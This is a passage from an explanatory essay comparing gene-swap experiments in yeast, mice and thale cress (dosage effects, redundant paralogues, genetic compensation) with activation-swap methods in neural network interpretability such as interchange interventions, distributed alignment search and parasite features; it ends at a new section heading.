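In *Stepwise Humanization of the Yeast TRAPP Core Enables Functional Analysis*, Abboud, Shokohi and colleagues (2026) tried this on TRAPP, a complex that helps direct membrane-wrapped cargo around the cell. *A Humanized Yeast Model for Studying TRAPP Complex Mutations* had already reported which human subunits work on their own. Abboud and colleagues started with three of these, C6B, C2L and C1, and then added the others.

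| Human subunit | In an otherwise yeast complex | In a partly human complex |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fails | Works once C1, C2L, C6B and a shortened C4 are present |
| C4 | Fails | Works beside C1, C2L and C6B if one domain is removed |
| C2 | Works | Works with C2L alone, fails in every other combination tested |
| C5 | Fails | Fails |

C3 behaved as the idea of matched surfaces predicts, but C2 did the opposite. It worked among yeast proteins and stopped working when more of its neighbours were human. So making a host more like the donor's own system doesn't always help the donor's parts work there. The final strain, which had five human subunits, grew at 30 °C but not at 25 °C or 37 °C, temperatures at which ordinary yeast grows well.

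Earlier attempts to replace whole modules also had mixed results. Jef Boeke's laboratory replaced all four core histones, the proteins around which DNA is wound, with human ones. Viable colonies were rare and grew very slowly. They soon gained mutations elsewhere in the genome that helped them cope, so the eventual success was partly due to changes in the host.

Ólafsson and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tried to improve these strains by adding CENP-A, the human histone that marks where chromosomes attach to the machinery that separates them. Adding it made the histone replacement less likely to succeed, and large amounts were toxic to ordinary yeast. They then tried replacing the four proteins of yeast's NDC80 complex, which binds microtubules during cell division, with the human versions. These failed individually, in every pair, in the two sets of three tested, and all together.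 One possible reason is that even a complete human complex must connect to the yeast proteins around it, including a ring-shaped complex that has no human relative.

Some of these experiments looked successful at first because a few colonies grew, but genetic tests showed that the colonies had kept or recovered the yeast genes. When Ólafsson and colleagues inserted the human genes directly into the genome, every colony they checked also carried the yeast version. They also could not reproduce an earlier report that human NDC80 fully replaces its yeast counterpart. Growth is evidence of replacement only if the researcher has confirmed that the host's own gene is gone.

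### Which traits come back?

A yeast cell can survive on a replacement that does only part of the original's work. *Systematic Humanization of the Yeast Cytoskeleton* followed human genes beyond simple growth. The yeast gene CDC10 encodes a septin, one of the proteins that form a scaffold where a daughter cell buds off. Cells without it can grow, but they mate badly and form spores badly. Garge and colleagues tested human septins in such cells and got a different answer for each trait:

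- Every human septin they assayed restored mating.
- Only four of 13 restored spore formation.
- With any of these four, the cells were abnormally long and had several nuclei, because they were not dividing properly.

All these human genes can replace CDC10 when the test is mating, but the four that Garge and colleagues examined for cell shape all failed that test. They attached a fluorescent label to one of the four, SEPT9, and found that it spread through the whole cell instead of gathering at the neck of the bud, where the yeast protein works. They concluded that the rescue was probably partial or indirect.

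Two human genes for beta-tubulin came closer to full replacement. They supported growth, mating and the cell divisions that produce spores when put at the native locus. In strains with only human beta-tubulin, 94% of spores survived with the gene TUBB4 and 84% with the other gene, compared with about 88% in ordinary yeast. But cells with TUBB4 were smaller than normal.

Mild conditions can also hide a defect. *Precise Replacement of Saccharomyces cerevisiae Proteasome Genes with Human Orthologs* describes yeast with human proteasome genes that grew surprisingly well in mild conditions. High temperature and protein-misfolding stress revealed that the human genes did not provide fully normal activity. The proteasome seems to have spare capacity in mild conditions, so a weaker version is enough.

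### Replacements at the native locus in mice

An animal has many more traits to check than a yeast cell. Mice without the gene Engrailed-1 lack much of the midbrain and cerebellum, have malformed limbs and die soon after birth. In 1995, Alexandra Joyner's laboratory put the coding sequence of its paralogue Engrailed-2 at the Engrailed-1 locus. The brain developed almost normally and most of the mice lived. Three years later, the laboratory inserted the fruit fly's engrailed gene instead. It too rescued the brain and most of the skeleton, but it did not restore the normal difference between the upper and lower sides of the limbs. Neither replacement prevented limb defects that appear after birth. The fly protein can therefore replace Engrailed-1 in the developing mouse brain but not in the paws.

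The paralogues Hoxa3 and Hoxd3 encode proteins that can replace each other, even though losing each gene causes different defects. Mice without Hoxa3 have no thymus, while mice without Hoxd3 have malformed vertebrae at the top of the neck. Mario Capecchi's laboratory swapped the two coding sequences in 2000 and found that each protein could perform the other's functions at the other's locus. The difference between the genes lay in where, when and how strongly the mouse expresses them.

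Myogenin and Myf5 both help cells become muscle. Mice without Myf5 died at birth with badly shortened ribs. In 1996, Rudolf Jaenisch's laboratory put myogenin in place of Myf5, and the ribs developed and the mice lived, which suggested that the two proteins were equivalent. A year later, the laboratory tested the swap in mice that also lacked MyoD, a third muscle gene. Myogenin could still start muscle formation, but the mice made too little muscle and died at birth, so it was a weaker substitute than the first experiment had suggested.

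In 2000, another group made new Myf5 mutants by a different method, and these mice had normal ribs. The original mutants probably had short ribs because the deletion had disturbed neighbouring genes. If so, losing Myf5 did not cause the defect, and the return of normal ribs is poor evidence that myogenin can do Myf5's work.

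## How do dosage and redundancy distort gene swaps?

A gene may fail to replace another because the cell makes the wrong amount of its protein, even though the protein itself would work. Conversely, a large excess of an unsuitable protein sometimes restores growth. If the host has other genes that do the same work, removing one of them may have no visible effect, so there is no defect for a replacement to correct.

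### Two ribosomal genes that seemed to have diverged

The thale cress *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a common laboratory plant, has two paralogues, RPL23aA and RPL23aB. Both encode a protein of the ribosome, which builds proteins, and the two versions share 95% of their amino acids. When researchers reduced the activity of RPL23aA, the plants grew poorly and looked abnormal, but plants with no working RPL23aB looked normal. Many papers therefore cited the pair as duplicates that had taken on different functions.

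Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Arabidopsis paralogous genes RPL23aA and RPL23aB encode functionally equivalent proteins*, tested whether RPL23aB could replace RPL23aA. They used a mutant whose damaged RPL23aA makes it small, with short roots and pointed first leaves, and added the coding sequence of RPL23aB under the RPL23aA promoter, so that the plant would make the B protein on the A gene's schedule. Of 21 independent lines, 15 recovered. Published RNA measurements suggest why the mutants of the two genes had looked so different. The activity of the two genes rises and falls together, but RPL23aA is much more active in every tissue examined, so a plant that loses it loses most of its supply of the two proteins. Xiong and colleagues concluded that the proteins are equivalent even though the genes are not.

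Besides rescuing leaf shape, the B protein largely corrected a second defect in the mutant, in which an unusually large share of ribosomes sat in groups on the same messenger RNA. But the mutant still had some RPL23aA activity. The foreign DNA that damages the gene lies ten letters past the end of the coding sequence, and most of the messenger RNA is intact. The experiment therefore shows that B protein can make up for a shortage of A protein, but not that a plant could live on B protein alone.

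### One dosage rule for nine genotypes

Crossing the two mutants produced plants with one damaged copy of each gene. These plants had pointed leaves even though they still had a normal copy of each gene. The dosage model can explain this failure to complement. Xiong and colleagues let the plants self-fertilise and genotyped 144 offspring.

An additive rule reproduces the result. A and B are normal copies, and a and b are damaged ones. In invented units, A supplies 4, a supplies 1, B supplies 2 and b supplies 0. Plants whose copies total 8 or more are normal, those with 6 or 7 have pointed leaves, and none with less than 6 appear.

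| Genotype | Total dose (invented units) | Plants with normal leaves | Plants with pointed leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA BB | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| AA Bb | 10 | 37 | 0 |
| AA bb | 8 | 19 | 0 |
| Aa BB | 9 | 26 | 0 |
| Aa Bb | 7 | 0 | 38 |
| Aa bb | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| aa BB | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| aa Bb | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| aa bb | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The units and thresholds are illustrative values chosen to fit the table, not measurements. They show how two proteins with identical abilities can produce different mutants. Losing both copies of B removes 4 units and leaves a normal plant, while damaging both copies of A removes 6 and leaves an abnormal one. The remaining activity of the damaged A copy also matters. If it supplied nothing and the other values stayed the same, aa BB and Aa bb would both total 4, which couldn't explain why aa BB plants grew and Aa bb plants never appeared.

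The rule also fits an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues gave the aa BB mutant extra copies of RPL23aB under its own, weaker promoter. Two extra copies would raise the total from 6 to 10, which is in the normal range, and 8 of 15 lines did look nearly normal. About 2% of the plants in each line still had three seed leaves instead of two, a defect also seen occasionally in the original mutant.

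The stage at which the missing plants were lost is less clear. All three missing genotypes require a pollen or egg cell that carries both a and b. If such cells work and the embryos die later, Aa Bb plants should make up 4/11 of the survivors, or about 52 of 144. If the cells themselves fail, the share should be 2/9, or 32. The actual number was 38, closer to the second figure. A shortage of ribosomal protein could cause either kind of loss, and the threshold need not be the same as for leaf shape. *Paralogous Genes Involved in Embryonic Development*, a review, makes the general point that the required dose can differ from one tissue to another.

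### Rescue by excess

If a protein does a missing job at one-twentieth of the proper speed, its normal amount does too little to help, but twenty times that amount could do the whole job. In the early 1980s, yeast geneticists looked for the gene behind a mutation by giving the mutant random pieces of normal yeast DNA on plasmids and seeing which cells recovered. *Gene Overexpression* (Prelich, 2012) explains that each cell kept 10 to 30 copies of these plasmids and that the searches occasionally returned the "wrong" gene, one from a different place in the genome. Such a gene is called a multicopy suppressor, or dosage suppressor, because extra copies of it relieve a defect in another gene.

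A multicopy suppressor, a gene that rescues a mutant when present in extra copies, doesn't have to do the missing job. Lee and Nurse rescued a fission yeast cdc2 mutant with the human counterpart of cdc2, which substitutes for the yeast gene. An excess of another yeast gene, suc1, also restores growth in a heat-sensitive cdc2 mutant, but it doesn't substitute for cdc2. As Prelich describes, the suc1 protein binds the cdc2 protein and regulates it.

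In *A genome wide dosage suppressor network reveals genomic robustness*, Patra, Kon and colleagues (2016) looked for such rescues in budding yeast. They took 108 strains with conditional-lethal mutations, which allow growth at 25 °C but not at higher temperatures, and overexpressed nearly every yeast gene in each. In 53 of the strains, overexpressing at least one other gene restored growth at the higher temperatures. They confirmed 660 combinations of mutant and suppressor, about 12 per rescued strain, involving 517 suppressor genes.

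Shared ancestry explains few of these rescues. Only 93 of the 517 suppressors have a known paralogue from the yeast's ancient genome duplication, which is no more than expected by chance. In 547 of the 660 combinations, the two genes had no previously recorded physical or genetic interaction.

Some suppressors seem to work indirectly. The gene SMC2 helps compact chromosomes before ordinary cell division. Yeast cells with a faulty SMC2 recovered when they made excess Mek1, a protein that yeast normally uses only in meiosis, the divisions that produce spores. Patra and colleagues then tested 37 more genes, some for meiotic recombination and others for protein complexes related to the one containing Smc2, and 29 rescued the mutant. They propose that the meiotic proteins prevent or undo harmful connections between the copied chromosomes. If so, these proteins remove a consequence of the defect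 without replacing Smc2's function.

Deleting the host's whole gene, as Ólafsson and colleagues recommend, rules out rescues that work through its damaged protein, but not rescues that bypass the missing function. Ten of the 53 rescued strains had complete deletions, and these ten had about as many suppressors each as the strains with altered proteins. A stricter test puts a single copy of the donor gene under the host gene's own controls, which excludes rescues that depend on an abnormal amount of the donor gene's product.

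Rescue by excess also depends on the details of the experiment. Patra and colleagues retested 57 suppressor relationships from earlier papers and confirmed only 15. They attribute the mismatch to differences in strains, mutations, plasmid copy number and promoters, and regard each confirmed rescue as true under at least one set of conditions.

### Failure by excess

Kachroo, Laurent and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic bacterialization of yeast genes identifies a near-universally swappable pathway*, looked more closely at UROS, the human haem gene that is toxic to yeast under a permanently active foreign promoter. It stopped growth even in cells that still had HEM4, the equivalent yeast gene, so its failure to replace HEM4 could not show whether it can do the same job. When they put UROS in HEM4's place in the genome, the cells grew about as well as ordinary yeast.

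They also ran the same test with HEM4 itself. Yeast's own gene was toxic under the permanently active promoter and could not replace the missing copy, but it could under its native promoter. When a gene cannot replace itself in a test, the test conditions are at fault. In the same control for six bacterial genes that had failed to replace yeast genes, the yeast genes worked well under the foreign promoter. This rules out a general problem with the promoter, although the bacterial proteins could still be toxic or unstable in yeast.

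Too little protein can also cause a false failure. Four of the bacterial genes that failed at first had an unusual start codon, the three DNA letters where translation into protein begins. After the researchers changed it to the standard one, two of the four could replace their yeast counterparts, most likely because yeast had made too little protein from the original sequences.

Human genes are fairly often toxic to yeast. The 2022 review by Kachroo and colleagues cites a screen of several thousand human genes, of which more than 500 were toxic. In some cases the harm comes from what the protein does, not just from the burden of making it. Human MAPK14 kills yeast when overexpressed, but mutations that abolish its activity remove the toxicity. A gene like this can fail a replacement test because its protein is active.

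### Paralogues that mask each other

If two paralogues do the same job, deleting only one may change nothing, so a researcher has to remove both to expose it.

Yeast geneticists measure the effect of combined deletions by fitness, usually estimated from colony size, with normal yeast at 1. If deletions of genes $i$ and $j$ act independently, the double mutant's fitness should be the product of the two single-mutant values. The interaction is the difference from that expectation:

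$$\varepsilon_{ij} = f_{ij} - f_i f_j.$$

For example, if two deletions each leave a fitness of 0.95, the double mutant should have a fitness of about 0.90. If its fitness is only 0.40, the interaction is −0.50. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, in which cells survive either mutation alone but not both together. *Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier surveys in which about 30% of duplicate pairs interacted, compared with about 3.6% of random pairs.

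A negative interaction shows that the cell needs at least one of the two genes, but not how much of their work they share. To measure this, Kuzmin and colleagues added a third mutation. They took 240 pairs of paralogues that yeast can live without and combined each single and double deletion with mutations in about 1,200 other genes. If paralogues P and Q do different work, deleting either one should produce negative interactions with some of the other genes. If each can do the other's work, most of the negative interactions should appear only when both are missing.

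The score for a triple mutant subtracts everything that the single and double mutants predict:

$$\tau_{PQC} = f_{PQC} - \left(f_P f_Q f_C + \varepsilon_{PQ} f_C + \varepsilon_{PC} f_Q + \varepsilon_{QC} f_P\right).$$

Suppose that deleting P or Q alone has no effect on fitness, deleting both reduces it to 0.9, and a mutation in a third gene, C, also reduces it to 0.9. Suppose also that neither paralogue interacts with C by itself. The triple mutant should then have a fitness of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If its fitness is actually 0.40, the score is −0.41, and this dependence on C would not be detected in any experiment that removed only one paralogue.

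For each pair, Kuzmin and colleagues calculated the fraction of negative interactions that appeared only in the triple mutant. Of the 161 pairs with enough interactions to judge, 114 had a fraction below 0.4, which indicates that the paralogues have largely diverged. The other 47 had higher fractions, which suggests that they share more function. MRS3 and MRS4, which encode very similar proteins that carry iron into mitochondria, scored about 0.85. SKI7 and HBS1, whose proteins both recognise stalled ribosomes but respond to different kinds of stall, scored low.

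The 114 and 47 are not a fair sample of all duplicates. Kuzmin and colleagues had to exclude synthetic lethal pairs, in which yeast needs at least one of the two genes to survive, because a strain lacking both would die before they could add the third mutation.

The choice of formula also affects individual results. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, argue that the triple-mutant score mixes two scales because it multiplies fitness values to form an expectation but then subtracts. In an invented example where each single mutant has a fitness of 0.8 and each double mutant 0.4, the formula predicts an impossible triple-mutant fitness of −0.064, so any living triple mutant would count as a positive interaction. A formula that uses ratios throughout predicts 0.125, so a triple mutant at 0.10 would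 count as a negative interaction. When Chitra and colleagues applied the ratio formula to 7,957 three-gene interactions from two of the Kuzmin group's studies, 12% changed sign. They also found nearly 500 additional negative interactions, which were enriched for signs of redundancy.

### When a mutation raises the activity of related genes

Masking can also develop in response to the mutation itself. In 2015, Rossi and colleagues compared two ways of disabling egfl7, a zebrafish gene involved in building blood vessels. Fish with a mutation in the gene had no obvious defects, but embryos treated with a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that blocks a gene's messenger RNA, had severely malformed vessels. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* summarises a likely reason, which is that the emilins, genes for other proteins in the material around cells,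 had become more active in the mutants but not in the treated embryos.

Another possible explanation was that the morpholino had damaged something besides egfl7. Rossi and colleagues tested this by giving it to the mutants too. The mutants were less sensitive to it than their normal siblings, whereas a purely toxic side effect should have harmed both groups equally.

El-Brolosy and colleagues reported in 2019 that the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA can trigger greater activity in genes with similar sequences. Many mutated genes still produce RNA, which the cell recognises as defective and destroys. Mutants that made no RNA from the damaged gene didn't show this response and tended to have worse defects. Two ways of knocking out the same gene can therefore produce different hosts for a replacement test, one of which has already compensated for part of the damage.

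This response does not always occur. In zebrafish with a mutation in appb, a relative of the human gene for amyloid precursor protein, two related genes became more active. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports that this required the mutant RNA to break down and did not depend on the amount of protein. In human cells, however, the compensation appeared only early in their development into neurons. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* reports that zebrafish with a chsy1 mutation were healthier than morpholino experiments had suggested, yet related genes were no more active than usual.

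Loss of the protein can have a similar effect through a different mechanism. In mice, the ribosomal protein RPL22 normally limits the activity of its paralogue, Rpl22l1. *Genetic compensation*, a review, explains that without RPL22 the paralogue becomes more active, and the mice make proteins normally. Deleting the whole Rpl22 gene, so that no RNA is made from it, would not prevent this. A researcher who put a donor gene in its place would also have to measure Rpl22l1 to find out whether the donor or the paralogue was replacing RPL22.

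Xiong and colleagues found that RPL23aB did not become more active to compensate for a damaged RPL23aA in their thale cress. An earlier study had found the same for RPL23aA when RPL23aB was damaged. The additive rule can therefore treat each gene's contribution as fixed.

### Duplicates that depend on each other

Having two copies of a gene doesn't always protect a cell against the loss of one. In 2017, Diss and colleagues measured which proteins in yeast bind to one another, then deleted one member of each of 56 pairs of paralogues and measured again. In 22 pairs, the remaining paralogue compensated for lost contacts, but in about as many, it lost contacts of its own because it needed its partner to keep them. The dependent paralogues generally bind each other and tend to descend from a protein that bound copies of itself.

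Deletions and swaps are both harder to interpret when P and Q work only as a joined pair. Deleting either one disables both, so the two mutants have the same defect. That does not mean P and Q do the same job, because extra copies of P would not make up for a missing Q. A donor that restores function in place of Q has to be able to bind P, and a donor that fails may do so only because it cannot bind P.

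A pair of genes can also fall into more than one class. Yeast can live without FPR3 or FPR4, whose proteins help to assemble DNA around histones, but it grows poorly when it lacks both. In *Histone Chaperone Paralogs Have Redundant, Cooperative, and Divergent Functions in Yeast*, researchers combined these deletions with thousands of others and found some functions that the two genes share, some that need both and some that belong to only one. FPR4 could therefore replace FPR3 in a test of one function and fail to do so in a test of another.

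## What does swapping activations between inputs test?

Mario Capecchi's laboratory compared two genes by exchanging the coding sequences of Hoxa3 and Hoxd3. The standard swap in a neural network involves only one site, which is any place where researchers can read and overwrite activations, such as the residual stream after one layer at one word. A researcher runs the network on one input but replaces the site's activations with those from the same site on another input. The result is evidence about what information the site carries, but it doesn't show whether a second site has the same function.

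Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The input that the network is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the swapped-in value is the source. If $h(x)$ is the site's value on input $x$, and $g$ is everything the network computes from that value and the rest of the input, the output after the swap is

$$y^{s \to b} = g\big(b, h(s)\big),$$

where $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source.

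Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one site holds the sum of the first two. The base is (1, 2, 3), for which the network normally outputs 6. The source is (4, 5, 6), whose first two numbers add to 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying the site's value from source to base should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Each number in this source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so a site that held any two of the numbers would also give 12. A less regular source, such as (4, 9, 20), would distinguish between these possibilities. The table assumes that the rest of the network adds in whatever numbers the site doesn't hold.

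| What the site holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 9, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| First number | 9 | 9 |
| Second number | 9 | 13 |
| Third number | 9 | 23 |
| First + second | 12 | 16 |
| First + third | 12 | 26 |
| Second + third | 12 | 30 |
| All three | 15 | 33 |

Swaps that should not change the answer are also useful. The first two numbers of (0, 3, 8) add up to 3, as they do in the base, so swapping in its activation should leave the answer at 6. If the answer changes, the site carries something other than, or in addition to, that sum.

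### Scoring many swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the hypothesis's prediction. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) treats a high score as meaning that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Later work gives reasons to be more cautious about this interpretation.

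A swap test's score needs a baseline. Suppose the hypothesis is that a site holds the carry in two-digit addition, meaning whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more. If the ones digits are random, 45% of problems have a carry, so two random problems agree about it in 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of pairs. For those pairs, the hypothesis predicts that swapping the site's activations won't change the answer. A site with no influence on the answer would therefore score 50.5%, as long as the network adds correctly.

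*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces interchange interventions to two 2020 papers, one led by Vig and the other by Geiger. Vig's group followed gender bias through the layers of a transformer. From 2021 on, Geiger and others connected the swaps to the theory of causal abstraction and developed the accuracy score. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), Wu and others made the approach practical for large language models in 2023. Many papers call the same operation activation patching.

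### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction specifies what it would mean for a network to implement an algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In either model, a researcher can force a variable to take some value and work out what follows. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm:

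$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates the interventions.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses the example of a petition on which 99 people vote. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The summary has one variable for each group of 33 people, which counts the group's yes votes. The petition passes if the three counts add up to more than 49. If a researcher forces exactly 20 people in the first group to vote yes, the detailed model gives the same result as the summary with that group's count set to 20.

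The full kind of abstraction, which Lorenz and Tull call constructive, requires this agreement for every combination of votes that a researcher could impose. Interchange abstraction requires it only for combinations that the detailed model produces on some input. It is weaker because a wrong summary can pass if the model never produces the cases that would expose it. Suppose the first group always votes as a block. A summary that multiplies the first member's vote by 33 will pass every interchange test. But if a researcher makes that member vote yes and the other 32 vote no, the summary counts 33 yes votes instead of 1.

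Lorenz and Tull explain that researchers accept the weaker version because they may be unable to check arbitrary values. Geiger and colleagues use a definition that lets the translation omit some of the network's internal values, which narrows the difference between the two kinds. But imposing arbitrary values can put the network into states it never normally reaches. Even a value from a real source can do this when combined with the base's other values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem.

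In practice, interchange intervention accuracy measures less than even the weaker definition requires, because it is an average over a sample of input pairs and the definition covers every pair.

### Variables spread across neurons

Swapping whole neurons works only if the variable has neurons to itself. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that networks often spread information across overlapping directions instead. In the adding network, let $p$ be the sum of the first two numbers and $q$ the third number, and suppose that two neurons hold mixtures of them:

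$$n_1 = 0.6p + 0.8q, \qquad n_2 = 0.8p - 0.6q.$$

The network then computes its answer as $1.4n_1 + 0.2n_2$, which equals $p + q$. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the swaps give these results:

| What the researcher swaps | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| First neuron | 10.2 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| Second neuron | 4.2 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Both neurons | 10.2 | 3.6 | 15 |
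| Only $p$ | 7.8 | 5.4 | 12 |

No swap of whole neurons gives 12, even though the site does hold the sum of the first two numbers. To swap only $p$, the researcher has to convert the two activations into $p$ and $q$, take $p$ from the source, keep $q$ from the base, and convert back. For one source, the general formula is

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big((I - P)\,R\,h(b) + P\,R\,h(s)\Big).$$

$R$ is an orthogonal matrix, which turns or reflects the axes without stretching them. Papers usually call it a rotation. $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, while $I - P$ keeps the others and sets the chosen ones to zero. The network then continues from $h^{*}$ as if it had computed that value itself.

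Researchers rarely know $R$ in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds it by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a site and the number of coordinates to swap. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer the network should give after the swap. Training adjusts $R$ to make those answers more likely but keeps the network's weights fixed. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

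In an early success, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. The natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues recount that the researchers could not find these intermediate results in any set of neurons, but could find them after rotating the network's activations.

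### Why the test does not compare two parts

Suppose two sites in the adding network, A and B, both score 100% on the hypothesis that they hold the sum of the first two numbers. This would be good evidence that they carry the same variable, but they could still have different roles. For example, A might compute the sum while B only passes it on to later layers. The two sites also might not be interchangeable, because they can encode the sum differently.

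For example, if the sum is $v$, A might store $v$ while B stores $1 - 2v$. Suppose a researcher copies A's value of 9 from the source into B on the base (1, 2, 3). The later layers treat 9 as the code for a sum of −4, because 1 − 2(−4) = 9, and the network outputs −4 + 3 = −1. If the researcher first translates 9 into B's code, which gives −17, the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

Comparing two sites therefore requires swapping activations between them and using a map to translate A's code into B's. The researcher would fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. A successful swap would show that the layers after B can use A's information once it is in B's code, but not that A and B obtained the information in the same way. As with human β2 in the yeast proteasome, a failure without such an adapter is only weak evidence that the two parts cannot do the same work.

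Copying a head's state from one prompt to the same head on another prompt involves only one head, so it doesn't compare two parts. Comparing whole networks is a different task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses whether two networks share an interpretation.

### Several explanations can pass

A perfect score may not identify one algorithm, even for a single network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to list the possible explanations.

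XOR can be built from simpler steps in more than one way. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 only if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same output, but they use different intermediate variables, so they are different hypotheses about what the network computes internally.

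Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of a network in two ways. They started from the network and found 85 circuits, or subsets of its parts, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with about 536 possible interpretations on average. They also started from candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings between an algorithm and places in the network. Some of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

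Researchers could reasonably prefer an explanation that is simpler or better at predicting new cases, but they would be adding a criterion, since all of these explanations had passed the original tests. A larger network would not obviously have fewer alternative explanations, and nobody could list them all.

### When the map does the work

A rotation can only reorient the axes of a site's activations. Some networks may encode variables in more complicated ways, which is a reason to allow non-linear maps in place of $R$. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with almost any network that performs it. The proof assumes that:

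- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, if a site's value is different for every input, a flexible enough map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. After the swap, the map can output a state that makes the remaining layers produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

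Their experiments went beyond the theorem by also aligning algorithms with networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm had an intermediate variable for the order in which the names appear. Of the Pythia language models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy when their weights were still random.

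Untrained networks are therefore a useful control. If a method finds the algorithm in a network with random weights, finding it in the trained network is weak evidence that training put it there. Rotations did better on this control. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But the rotations' accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so a rotation may also contribute some of the solution.

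### Restricting the map and testing new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its implications. If a translation lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that an explanation should do more, and in particular should predict what the network will do on inputs the researcher has not tried. An elaborate translation with little connection to how the network works is unlikely to do this. They therefore suggest restricting the maps and testing whether the result generalises.

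One argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read information in that form. There is also some evidence that they help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and others, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models behaved on altered versions of a task. For example, the currency might be changed in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers.

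The sentence-completion experiment shows why the new inputs have to differ meaningfully from the training inputs. The non-linear maps did well on test sentences that were not in the training set, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used training and test sentences with no names in common. A test set that recombined familiar names would not have revealed this failure.

But a linear map can also produce a false match, and some false matches survive new inputs. Imagine a network whose state includes its finished answer, $t$, and a number $d$ that is 1 if the ones digits carry and 0 if they don't. Nothing later in the network uses $d$. A researcher can convert the state into the coordinates $u = d$ and $w = t - 10d$, which is a reversible linear change. Taking $u$ from the source and $w$ from the base gives

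$$t^{*} = t_b - 10d_b + 10d_s.$$

With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the answer changes from 91 to 91 − 10 + 0 = 81. A network that used a carry variable would give the same answer if the swap turned that variable off. The formula gives the predicted answer for every other pair too, so testing more addition problems would never reveal the mistake. A rotation could not do this here, because any single rotated coordinate that changed $t$ would also bring over part of the source's answer.

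In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a false match a parasite feature. The map joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that linear maps can always do this if the first direction separates the inputs well enough and the second steers the output reliably. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

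They also found a probable case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Earlier researchers had used rotations to look for a carry variable in the model and failed to find one. Sutter and colleagues followed the rotation with an unrestricted linear map on two coordinates, and the swaps then changed the tens digit as the carry hypothesis predicts, including on held-out test problems. To see whether the model needed those two dimensions, they deleted them at the layer where the swaps worked best. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they deleted two random dimensions.

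Two further results suggest that the map itself had created the connection between the carry information and the answer. When Sutter and colleagues plotted the two dimensions, the direction that separated problems with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could line up in a comparison case where a language model does match verbs to singular and plural subjects. The researchers could also train maps that used the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as part of addition.

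The deletion result is strong but not conclusive evidence, because other components might have compensated for the missing dimensions. It also doesn't rule out a real carry variable elsewhere in Llama, perhaps in a non-linear form.

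## What does it show when one layer or head can take another's place in the same network?

Researchers can compare two parts of one network by moving weights instead of activations. The layers of a typical transformer share one design and differ only in their weights, so any layer's weights will run in any other layer's place.

### Four ways to change a pair of layers

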